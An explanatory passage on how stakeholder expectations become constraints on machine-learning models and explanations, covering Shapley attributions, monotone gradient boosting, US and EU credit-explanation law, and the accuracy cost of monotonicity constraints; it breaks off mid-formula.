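# Stakeholder expectations as constraints on machine-learning explanations

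## From a stakeholder's expectation to a constraint on a model

In explainable machine learning, a stakeholder expectation is a view about how a model should behave or how an explanation of it should look. The stakeholder may be a developer, a regulator, a domain expert, a user, or a person about whom the model makes a decision. Some expectations are precise enough to express mathematically. For example, a developer can write "late payments should raise the risk of default" as an inequality, then design, train or select a model that satisfies it. Such work appears in credit scoring, medicine, criminal justice and the allocation of donated food. It raises the questions of whether a model can meet an expectation, what trade-offs this involves, and whether the model should meet it.

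For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, based on four features, or input variables: income, number of late payments, length of credit history, and revolving utilisation, which is the share of an applicant's card limits already in use. A loan officer expects late payments to raise the estimated risk, because in her experience late payers default more often. A compliance officer expects late payments to count for more than length of credit history, because young applicants have short histories through no fault of their own. A refused applicant wants an explanation in terms of income and late payments, and has never heard of revolving utilisation.

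Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort stakeholders by what they know and want. Bankers have high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge, compliance officers have a medium amount of both, and customers have little of either. Developers have technical knowledge but little domain knowledge. One person can fill several roles, but the person who holds an expectation usually can't write it as a constraint. Someone has to translate it, and most of the difficulties below arise in that translation.

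### Feature attribution

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much a feature contributed to one prediction, or to a model's predictions overall. Permutation importance and Shapley values are two common ways to compute one, and they measure different things.

Permutation importance describes the model as a whole. The analyst records the model's average error, shuffles the late-payment column so that each applicant gets another applicant's number, and records the error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before it and call the ratio model reliance. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a feature as positively correlated with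 the outcome but the true correlation is negative, so shuffling reduces the error. The ratio can show that late payments matter more to the model than income, but not whether they raise or lower the predicted risk.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. In machine learning they give each feature a signed share of a single prediction. The calculation needs a baseline, meaning reference values that stand in for a feature when it is "absent". Starting from the baseline, the analyst switches the features to the applicant's real values one at a time, notes how far the output moves at each switch, and averages over every possible order of switching. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S have their real values. With n features, feature i then gets

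φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that leaves out i.

*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy risk score. The score adds 0.2 for each payment more than two months late and 0.1 for each payment one to two months late, up to a ceiling of 0.3. Suppose an applicant has three of the longer delays and one shorter delay, and the baseline has none. Adding the longer delays first raises the score by 0.3. Adding them after the shorter delay raises it by only 0.2, because the score is already 0.1. Their Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The shorter delay adds 0.1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.05.

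Chen and Guo (2026) set out the four axioms that single out this formula in *Shapley in Context*. The attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline output (completeness). Features that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares (symmetry), and a feature that never changes the output gets zero (dummy). The attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions (linearity). These axioms determine the formula but not how to apply it to a model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that analysts apply it in many different ways, that these give very different results, and that some assign non-zero attributions to features the model never uses. They proposed the single-baseline version above, Baseline Shapley. A constraint on a Shapley value is therefore not well defined until someone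 has chosen the baseline.

### What practitioners compare

If the numbers depend this much on the method, it is unclear what a stakeholder should have expectations about. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* provides the most direct evidence. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, all regular users of attribution methods, and asked what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one (84%) named a different set of top features, 19 (76%) a different direction for a top feature, and 18 (72%) a different order among the top features. Sixteen (64%) also looked at the relative order of particular features, including one who checked whether salary outranked credit score in loan approvals. Another participant had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another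 in which it counted against the denial, and would trust the prediction only with the first.

Almost nobody compared the raw values, and 24 of the 25 (96%) thought that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME fits a simple linear model around one case and outputs that model's coefficients, while SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, outputs shares of the predicted probability. Signs and orders at least look comparable across methods, which largely explains why people usually write expectations as signs and orders rather than amounts. For signs, this appearance is partly misleading, for a reason explained below. The sample was small and consisted of people who build and analyse models, not people subject to them, so the figures are only suggestive about loan officers and applicants.

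In a separate online survey, also of 25 people, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Of the reasons participants gave, 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered such conflicts at work, half had a personal rule of thumb for choosing a method and another 36% had no way of resolving them. Some participants were therefore already using their expectations to choose between explanations, informally and after seeing them.

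According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement between two methods is informative only if they share a baseline and the other settings that define what they compute. Otherwise the methods measure different quantities, so disagreement is expected.

### Directional and ranking constraints

A directional constraint fixes the sign of a feature's effect or of its attribution. The loan officer's expectation, as a constraint on the effect, is a requirement of monotonicity. For any two applicants x and x* who are alike except that x* has more late payments, the model f must satisfy

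f(x) ≤ f(x*).

As a constraint on the attribution, the same expectation becomes φ(late payments) ≥ 0 for whichever applicants the loan officer has in mind.

A ranking constraint compares features. The compliance officer's expectation becomes |φ(late payments)| ≥ |φ(credit history)|, where the bars discard the sign. It can apply to one applicant's prediction or, with a measure such as permutation importance, to the model overall. (Pairwise monotonicity, the property that an increase in one feature moves the output at least as much as an equal increase in another, is a related demand on the model itself.)

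Someone who ranks all four of the bank's features gives a complete order, which settles six pairwise comparisons. Few people have views on all six, and the compliance officer has a view on only one. A partial order contains only the comparisons a person is willing to make and leaves the other pairs incomparable. The comparisons must still be transitive, so if income outranks late payments and late payments outrank credit history, then income outranks credit history.

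Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, use partial orders in the reverse direction, to report what models agree on. They trained five neural networks on an artificial problem in which two features had exactly symmetrical roles. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first, while the second most accurate network ranked the first above the second. Averaging across the networks ranks the second feature higher, a difference that does not exist in the process that generated the data. Laberge and colleagues leave the pair incomparable and report only that both outrank a third feature. The same caution applies when collecting expectations, because a form that forces people to rank everything will produce some rankings that nobody believes.

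The Spearman correlation is a common score for how well a model's ranking matches a stakeholder's complete order, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. With four features, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the score from 1 to 0.8, wherever they are in the list. A stakeholder who mainly cares about the top feature would consider a swap at the top worse than one at the bottom.

Constraints also differ in force. A hard constraint rules out every solution that breaks it, while a soft constraint allows a breach at a price. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, put both into one framework, using counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Each candidate change has a cost that grows with its distance from the applicant's present situation, plus a charge for incompatibility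 with what the user knows or can do. To forbid advice such as "decrease your age", the charge can be an arbitrarily large number, so that a forbidden candidate never wins. Their own method is soft. For an applicant x and a candidate e it minimises

‖x − e‖² + λ ‖x − e‖²ᵤ,

where the subscript u restricts the distance to features unfamiliar to the user. With λ = 3, moving an unfamiliar feature by one unit costs as much as moving a familiar one by two. Jeyasothy and colleagues chose a soft constraint because a search confined to familiar features may never reach the point where the decision changes, and the user would then get no explanation at all. The price of that flexibility is that someone has to choose λ, and has to check afterwards how often the result breaks the constraint.

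### Two meanings of direction

Suppose that each late payment adds 0.3 to the bank's risk score, whatever the other features are. The slope is positive everywhere, as the loan officer expects. Now take two late payments as the baseline, and consider an applicant with none. In an additive model, as Laberge and colleagues note, a feature's attribution is its effect at the applicant's own value minus its average effect in the reference group. Here that gives

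0.3 × (0 − 2) = −0.6.

An applicant with two late payments gets 0, and one with five gets +0.9. A loan officer who sees −0.6 beside "late payments" might conclude that the model has the relationship backwards. The number means only that this applicant has fewer late payments than the baseline.

So "late payments should raise risk" can be translated into a statement about the model's slope or about the sign of an attribution. The sign can be inferred fairly safely from the slope. Chen proved that if a model is monotone in a feature, Baseline Shapley gives that feature a non-negative attribution whenever the applicant's values are at or above the baseline. The same holds for integrated gradients, a method that accumulates the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. The guarantee does not hold below the baseline, as the −0.6 shows.

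Chen and Guo define the expectation relative to a baseline. They require that a feature's attribution not be negative if replacing its baseline value with its actual value never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the input. This version works even for words, which have no numerical slope. In their example, a language model for financial text gave a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings a sentiment score of 0.94, compared with −0.04 for a neutral baseline sentence. The word "strong" received 0.95 of the 0.98 difference.

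*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. It proves that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of these methods cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. The sign of an attribution is therefore not a reliable guide to the slope, partly because the attribution depends on the model's behaviour at a baseline that may be far from the applicant. For example, a model's estimated risk might rise from 0 with no late payments to 0.9 with three, then drop to 0.6 with four. Against a baseline of no late payments, an applicant with three gets an attribution of +0.9, yet a fourth would lower the estimated risk. Linear models do not have this problem. For richer models,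 the paper recommends testing the slope directly by changing the feature and rerunning the model many times.

Rankings depend on the baseline too. An applicant whose late payments equal the baseline gets an attribution of zero for them, so the compliance officer's ranking will usually fail for that applicant, no matter how heavily the model weighs late payments. For values above the baseline, Chen's remedy is to divide each attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline before comparing. Ranking features by their overall importance also avoids the problem.

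### Where a constraint can act

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019) lists four points at which prior knowledge can enter a learning system: the training data, the set of models under consideration, the learning algorithm, and the final model. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) adds the explanation method. A slightly different grouping is more convenient for expectations about explanations.

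| Where the constraint acts | Example in the loan model | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's form | The developer considers only models in which risk never falls as late payments rise | Predictions and explanations, with a guarantee on the slope |
| Training | The training procedure adds a penalty when late payments get the wrong sign | Predictions and explanations, usually without a guarantee |
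| The choice among trained models | The bank trains many accurate models and keeps one that ranks late payments above credit history | Which model the bank uses |
| The displayed explanation | The letter to the applicant mentions only familiar features | The letter, and nothing about the decision |

Choosing among trained models requires a pool to choose from. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Its name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. In the notation of Fisher and colleagues, for a class of models F, a loss L, a reference model f₀ (here the best one) and a tolerance ε,

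R(ε) = { f in F : expected L(f) ≤ expected L(f₀) + ε }.

They then find the lowest and highest reliance on a feature in this set. This range helps determine whether a model can meet a stakeholder's expectation. If every good loan model had a reliance on late payments between 1.3 and 1.8, a stakeholder who wanted late payments not to matter at all would have to accept a larger error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EXAGREE*, search among similarly accurate models for the one whose explanation best fits a stakeholder's ranking.

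Such a search often has many options. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed on at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% had none in common. On census data, a fairness audit could flag sex as an important feature when it used a logistic regression's explanation and miss it when it used a tree-based model's, even though both models made the same prediction.

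Models with similar average error can still treat individuals differently. In a house-price example, Laberge and colleagues accepted models with only $200 more error than the best one. Those models' estimates for the cheapest house in the data, at $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. Two equally accurate loan models could also disagree about an applicant, and choosing between them based on their explanations would then decide who gets a loan.

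### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how well it matches what a stakeholder expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), a study of trust among laypeople and domain experts, measures faithfulness and agreement with prior knowledge separately. Its faithfulness score is the share of points near the case being explained at which a simple explanatory model gives the same or a similar output as the original model.

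Checking faithfulness is harder than defining it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which checks whether the features named in an explanation support the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether the prediction weakens without them. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a past bankruptcy or many late payments, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy is sufficient, but it fails on comprehensiveness because the late payments would still lead to a refusal if the bankruptcy were removed.

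The choice of measure matters legally because US creditors who refuse a loan must state the principal reasons, which must reflect the real basis of the decision. Shanklin and colleagues see the measures as different ways of completing an incomplete definition, and argue that the setting in which an explanation is used must justify the choice.

The four places in the table affect plausibility and faithfulness differently. A constraint on form, on training or on model choice can make an explanation more plausible without making it less faithful, because the model behaves more as the stakeholder expects, though it may be a worse model as a result. A constraint on the display leaves the model unchanged, so any gain in plausibility comes from selection or distortion. Selection can be harmless. Jeyasothy and colleagues imagine a patient at risk of diabetes who is advised to run 30 minutes longer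 and lose 2 kg, instead of getting advice about blood sugar and carbohydrates. If each set of changes would alter the prediction, both explanations are true of the model. An explanation that reports the attribution of −0.6 as +0.6 because a loan officer expects a plus sign is false. Leaving revolving utilisation out of a refusal letter falls between these two cases, and becomes serious if utilisation was the main reason for the refusal.

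### Three grounds for an expectation

The three people at the bank want different things for different kinds of reasons. The loan officer's expectation is a belief about the world. If repayment records showed that late payers default no more often than otherwise similar applicants, she would have reason to give up that belief, or at least to look for a flaw in the records.

The compliance officer's expectation is a norm about what may count in a lending decision. She could accept that a short credit history predicts default very well and still hold that it should not outweigh an applicant's own conduct. Default data therefore cannot refute her expectation, only measure how much accuracy the bank gives up by following it.

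The applicant wants a familiar explanation. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) built questionnaires to measure how well a group of users thinks it understands each feature, and tested them on 1,440 participants. Their loan example contrasts "income", which anyone can follow, with "character", which is ambiguous. The scores could help a developer choose features that users understand. However, they only measure perceived understanding, and a feature that people find sensible need not have any causal role in the outcome. Users also don't always need a familiar explanation. Jeyasothy and colleagues point out that an explanation may instead complement what the user already knows. For the applicant, that would mean explaining what revolving utilisation is.

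A constraint can rest on more than one of these grounds. Chen defends monotonicity in late payments with a claim about the world, that it can help a model to generalise, and a claim about fairness, that a person with more late payments should have the lower credit score, other things being equal. Both claims support the same inequality. If new data contradict it, a developer who has recorded only the inequality cannot tell whether to drop the constraint as a mistaken belief or keep it and accept the loss of accuracy.

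## Credit scoring: which way a feature should push the score

In lending, several groups decide which way a feature may push a score. Regulators fix a few directions by law, most clearly for age. A bank's model validators, who check models before the bank uses them, reject scorecards whose directions look wrong. Developers choose the remaining directions, usually from economic reasoning and earlier studies. Applicants don't choose any, but the law entitles them to learn why a lender refused them.

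### Age: a direction fixed by law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive variable only in a statistically sound scoring system, and only if the system does not assign a "negative factor or value" to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older). A loan officer who judges applications case by case may not count age directly and may use it only to assess something else, such as whether an applicant's income will last until the loan ends.

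The official commentary turns this into an inequality. Applicants aged 62 or older must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger class. If p(a) is the number of points for age a, then for every a of 62 or more,

p(a) ≥ the largest p(b) for any age b below 62.

Suppose a bank calculates from its repayment records that it should give 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 to those aged 30 to 49, 20 to those aged 50 to 61, and 15 to those aged 62 and over. The bank can keep the first three numbers but must raise the last to at least 25. This requirement is weaker than monotonicity. Points that never fall with age would satisfy it, but the younger classes can come in any order. Like the compliance officer's expectation about credit history, the requirement is a norm, so a bank must follow it even if its older customers default more often.

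The constraint applies only to systems that score age. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone else. Under the commentary, such a system does not count as scoring age, because the second card covers a wide age range that includes the elderly. If a lender puts elderly applicants on a card with a narrower age range, it must make sure the system does not count their age against them.

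The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but kept the age rule. The main change concerns differences in outcome between groups, which are discussed at the end of this section. The rules on evaluating applications don't specify whether late payments or utilisation should raise or lower a score, so those expectations have to come from another source.

### The duty to give reasons

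Regulation B also requires US lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Under § 1002.9(b)(2) (reproduced on a bankers' forum in *Reg B Adverse Action*), lenders cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's commentary does not require a particular number of reasons. In a circular about lenders' use of complex algorithms, the CFPB (2023) wrote that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors" the lender used. It added in its press release that lenders must disclose the reasons even if applicants are "surprised, upset, or angered" to learn what data the lender used.

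This requires the explanation to be faithful. If revolving utilisation was a principal reason for a refusal, the bank has to name it, even if the applicant has never heard of it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice applied this right to credit scoring in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a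 company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to the information.

Neither duty requires a lender to use a monotone model, but both give it a reason to. The model from the previous section estimates a risk of 0.9 for an applicant with three late payments and 0.6 for one with four. An accurate explanation for refusing the first applicant would have to include the fact that a fourth late payment would have helped. No lender wants to give that explanation, and it can't lawfully give a false one, so the practical remedy is to change the model.

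### How boosted trees keep a sign

To set monotonicity constraints, a developer typically labels a feature +1 if increasing it must never lower the estimated risk, −1 if increasing it must never raise the estimated risk, and 0 if it is unconstrained. In a linear scorecard, these constraints only restrict the sign of each coefficient. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, requires β ≥ 0 for risk-increasing variables and β ≤ 0 for risk-decreasing ones.

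Gradient boosting takes more work. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. An applicant ends up in one leaf of each tree, and the model adds the leaf values and converts the total into a probability. A sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing, and the conversion preserves order, so it is enough to make every tree monotone. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how three popular libraries do this. XGBoost and LightGBM mainly reject some splits and bound leaf values.

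Suppose the model so far gives each of 200 applicants a default risk of 0.2, and the next tree considers splitting them by late payments. Before any constraint, the value of a leaf is

(actual defaults − predicted defaults) / (Σ p(1 − p) + λ),

where p is each applicant's current estimated risk and λ is a setting that keeps leaf values small, here 4. Of the 100 applicants with fewer than two late payments, 14 defaulted where the model predicted 20, so their leaf gets −6/(16 + 4) = −0.3. Of the 100 with two or more, 30 defaulted, so theirs gets 10/20 = +0.5. The order is right and the algorithm can keep the split. If the values had come out the other way round, it would have rejected the split, however much it reduced the error.

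This check is not sufficient, because later splits on other features can undo it. Suppose that applicants with few late payments and a short credit history would get a leaf value of +0.3, and applicants with many late payments and a high income would get −0.2. Someone with a short history and a high income would then score +0.3 with one late payment and −0.2 with two. To prevent this, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the original two values, (−0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.1, and makes it a ceiling for every leaf on the "few" side and a floor for every leaf on the "many" side. Both leaves in the example become 0.1, so the second late payment no longer lowers the score.

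The midpoint rule is stricter than monotonicity requires. If the tree had never split the "few" side again, a leaf of −0.2 on the "many" side would have satisfied monotonicity because it is above −0.3, but the algorithm would still have raised it to 0.1. A constraint can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat even when the expectation behind it is true. CatBoost, the third library, uses symmetric trees, which use the same split at every node of a level, and adjusts the leaf values after each round.

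### What plausible signs cost

To measure this drawback, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without for each combination of five public datasets and the three libraries. Both models used the same training and test data, and Koklev chose the best settings for each from the same options, using three-fold cross-validation. Four of the datasets were split randomly, 70/30. For loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, Koklev trained on 2007–2015 and tested on 2017–2018, which is closer to how a lender would use a model.

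The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If someone picks one defaulter and one non-defaulter at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Koklev defines the price of monotonicity as the percentage of AUC lost:

(AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%.

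A fall from 0.80 to 0.78 is therefore a performance loss of 2.5%. The second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, so the performance loss is the percentage by which the score rises.

Koklev estimated uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. Each of 1,000 rounds drew a new test set from the old one with replacement, scored both models on it, and recorded the difference between their scores. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Scoring both models on the same draw removes the noise they share. The bootstrap never retrains the models, so the intervals leave out variation from the choice of training sample.

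| Dataset | Cases | Features constrained | AUC lost, intended signs | Brier score worsened, intended signs | AUC lost, reversed signs (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
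| Lending Club | about 1,050,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

The columns for intended signs average over the three libraries. For individual pairs of dataset and library, the constraints' effect on AUC ranged from a slight gain to a 2.9% loss, and the interval excluded zero in 10 of the 15 pairs. The libraries differed little, with average losses of 0.9% for XGBoost and LightGBM and 0.6% for CatBoost. CatBoost gained 0.5% from the constraints on the German data, but with only 300 test cases, the interval ran from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 0.8%.

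On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced predictive performance. Koklev suggests that they can act as regularisation, stopping the model from fitting chance patterns. In the Taiwan data, for instance, the unconstrained model's estimated risk dipped at some levels of repayment delay, and the constraint removed these dips, which Koklev calls spurious. Some of them may have been, but AUC fell measurably with all three libraries on that dataset, so the nine constraints together also removed some real signal.

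The Polish company bankruptcy data are the clear exception. AUC fell by 2.4% on average, the Brier score worsened by about 13% with every library, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects performance on the rare bankruptcies, fell by 14–16%. A bank that looked only at AUC would have underestimated how much performance worsened. Koklev tentatively suggests that 41 constraints were too many for about 10,500 companies. The share of constrained features can't fully explain the drop, because Give Me Some Credit had nearly the same share and its AUC fell by only 0.2%.

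Some of the Polish constraints may not fit how the ratios behave. One requires bankruptcy risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity. A company with liabilities of 50 and equity of 10 has a ratio of 5. If losses reduce its equity to −10, the ratio falls to −5, which the constraint treats as lower risk. Other features may correct for this, and Koklev didn't test how much any single constraint worsened performance, so this is only a possible part of the explanation.

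### Who chose the signs

Koklev chose the direction of each constrained feature's effect using economic reasoning, earlier credit-risk research, evidence from the training data, and a check that the feature's values ran in the expected order. Features with ambiguous evidence were left unconstrained. Koklev gives age as an example of a feature whose effects are often U-shaped, so by these criteria it is better left unconstrained unless diagnostics support a direction. A US lender that scored age would still have to give applicants over 62 the required minimum number of points.

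No panel of loan officers, regulators or applicants took part, which limits the results. The signs had already passed a check against the training data, so the small losses apply to expectations that roughly agree with the data. The results don't show how much would be lost by satisfying a stakeholder whose expectation conflicts with the data.

Second, one person's judgement can include signs that others would dispute. Koklev gives a one-line reason for every constraint, which makes them easy to examine. Only six of the nine Taiwan constraints concern repayment delays. Another makes risk rise with the amount of credit, reasoning that larger exposure goes with higher default risk. But banks usually give larger credit limits to customers they consider safer, so the opposite sign is at least as plausible. Koklev also required single people and others to have at least the estimated risk of married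 people, because they default more often on average. Such a sign can be reasonable as a belief about default rates but unacceptable as a rule for lending. Regulation B, for example, requires US lenders to evaluate married and unmarried applicants by the same standards.

### When two people expect opposite signs

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, higher income could never lower the estimated risk. These models lost 8.6% of AUC on average, compared with 0.9% for models with the intended constraints. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the reversed constraints reduced AUC by 21.2%. These percentages understate the loss, because a model that guesses at random still scores 0.5. If a model started at 0.85, a 21.2% loss would reduce its AUC to 0.67, removing about half of its advantage over random guessing.

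If the true relationship rises steadily and the constraint is reversed, the model does best by mostly ignoring the feature, because a flat line satisfies both "never falls" and "never rises". It doesn't have to learn that late payments are a good sign. Reversing a sign therefore worsens predictions by roughly as much as the lost information would have improved them. On Give Me Some Credit, the six reversed features included utilisation, income, debt ratio and all three counts of late payments, so the model had very little left to predict with.

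By the same reasoning, if two stakeholders expect opposite signs for one feature, a bank can meet both constraints everywhere only by using a model in which the feature has no effect. If the feature is informative, this compromise makes the model less accurate and probably pleases neither stakeholder.

If the disagreement is about the facts, the bank can train a model under each sign and compare the losses in performance. On Lending Club's data, the loss was 9.7% with the reversed signs and 0.1% with the intended ones, a gap that would settle most arguments about the signs as a set. On the German data, XGBoost lost 2.5% with the reversed signs and 1.1% with the intended ones, but both intervals included zero, so two people could reasonably go on disagreeing. The Polish comparison is also weak, since the loss with the intended signs was more than half the loss with the reversed ones. Koklev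 suggests reconsidering constraints when the loss they cause approaches that of reversed signs, and by that standard the Polish set should be reconsidered.

These figures come from reversing all the constraints at once. Stakeholders will more often disagree about a single feature, and constraining it in the wrong direction may reduce performance much less, because correlated features can compensate. The Taiwan data, for example, contain six monthly measures of repayment delay, and losing one might hardly matter. A bank would have to measure how much performance falls when the disputed feature is constrained the wrong way. It could also leave that feature unconstrained, or apply each sign over part of the range. If age has a U-shaped effect, people who expect risk to fall with age and people who expect it to rise may each be right about different applicants. Koklev mentions range-specific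 constraints as future work.

If the disagreement is about what a lender ought to count, the price is still worth knowing, but it doesn't decide the matter.

### Monotonicity as a norm

Two papers by Yew Lee Tan treat the whole constraint this way. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, calls monotonicity "a normative commitment rather than an empirical hypothesis". The constraint applies to exposures recorded each month, such as balances, utilisation or the depth of a delinquency. Raising any exposure in any month must not lower the risk score, and a model that breaks this rule is inadmissible however accurate it is.

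The paper's opening presents this as a requirement of regulated credit scoring. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, more carefully describes the strict version as a commitment the paper adopts, "not a regulatory mandate". Under US supervisory guidance, models should be conceptually sound and explainable, and monotonicity is a common way to meet that expectation.

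Tan's own model guarantees the property by keeping only two running summaries of an applicant's history:

eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ) and mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ)).

Here xₜ is the exposure in month t, α is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of older months, and g₁ and g₂ are non-decreasing functions that the model learns. The summary e is a recency-weighted total, and m is the value for the worst month so far. With α = 0.5 and g₁(x) = g₂(x) = x, exposures of 2, 0 and 4 give e = 4.5 and m = 4. Raising any exposure never lowers e or m, and the score is a non-decreasing function of both, so raising an exposure never lowers the score. This holds for every possible input, which a soft penalty during training can't guarantee.

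The norm also affects which models are worth comparing. Tan argues that comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one, as Koklev does, measures what lenders would lose by adopting a property their models already have. Lenders commonly feed monotone summaries, such as the highest balance in a year, into a boosted model with monotone constraints, which makes the whole system monotone. Tan therefore compares only models that satisfy the norm. On five large credit datasets, letting the model learn its own summaries added nothing when the final model could also use a large set of unconstrained features. It helped most when only auditable summaries were allowed.

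This is a reasonable way to choose a model after the bank has adopted the norm. It helps less in deciding whether to adopt the norm, because that requires knowing what the bank gives up. Koklev's figures come closer to showing this. Tan also introduces the norm by saying that larger exposures are expected to correspond to greater risk, which is a belief about the world. If that belief were false for some product, it would be odd to keep defending the norm as a pure commitment.

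Tan's rule can also conflict with other people's expectations. It excludes trends, because raising an early month's balance makes an upward trend flatter. Suppose two otherwise similar applicants have balances of 10, 20 and 30 and of 30, 30 and 30. A loan officer might well think the first is the greater risk, since that person's debt is rising. Under Tan's rule, the second must have at least as high a score. Both expectations sound sensible, but no model can meet both for these two applicants.

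### Directions given in a prompt

A developer can also state in words which way a feature should push the score. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 as an agent to build decision trees. Over up to 20 rounds, the agent inspects the data, edits a tree in small steps, and tests the result. The finished tree makes predictions without the language model. In one experiment, the prompt listed certain features and the direction in which each should push the prediction.

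To check the result, Yakushev and colleagues varied one feature at a time for individual cases and counted how often the prediction moved the wrong way. Their score is the share of cases without any violation minus the share that had one or more. A score of 1 means that no cases had a violation, and 0 means that half did.

| Dataset | Ordinary decision tree | GPT-5, told the directions | LightGBM with constraints |
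|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blog feedback | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Loan default | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-5's 0.99 means it violated the directions in about one case in 200. On the loan data, its tree reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary tree, 0.70 for a single constrained LightGBM tree, and 0.71 for 100 constrained LightGBM trees. The single constrained tree was therefore guaranteed to follow the directions and was at least as accurate as GPT-5's tree on that dataset.

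The comparison doesn't include a tree that GPT-5 built without being told the directions. GPT-5 presumably learned from its training data that late payments are a bad sign, so it might have produced a mostly monotone tree anyway. A more informative test would ask for a direction that conflicts with what it learned, as a stakeholder with an unusual expectation would. A prompt also can't guarantee in advance that the tree will follow the directions, although a developer can check every leaf of a single finished tree and reject it if it fails. The advantage of a prompt is that a loan officer could write one without knowing how to specify a constraint, and could include instructions that no library accepts as a setting.

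### Correct signs and unequal groups

Monotonicity can support a claim of fairness between two applicants who differ in one feature, as Chen argued, but it gives no information about how a model's scores are distributed across groups.

Suppose a bank scores people only on whether they have any late payments, and the sign is correct. In group A, 80% have none and fall into the low-risk band, while in group B only 50% do. Every directional constraint holds, and group B still gets far more refusals. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* therefore adds a separate fairness constraint. For each score band k, it takes the shares of the two groups in that band, P₀(k) and P₁(k), and requires

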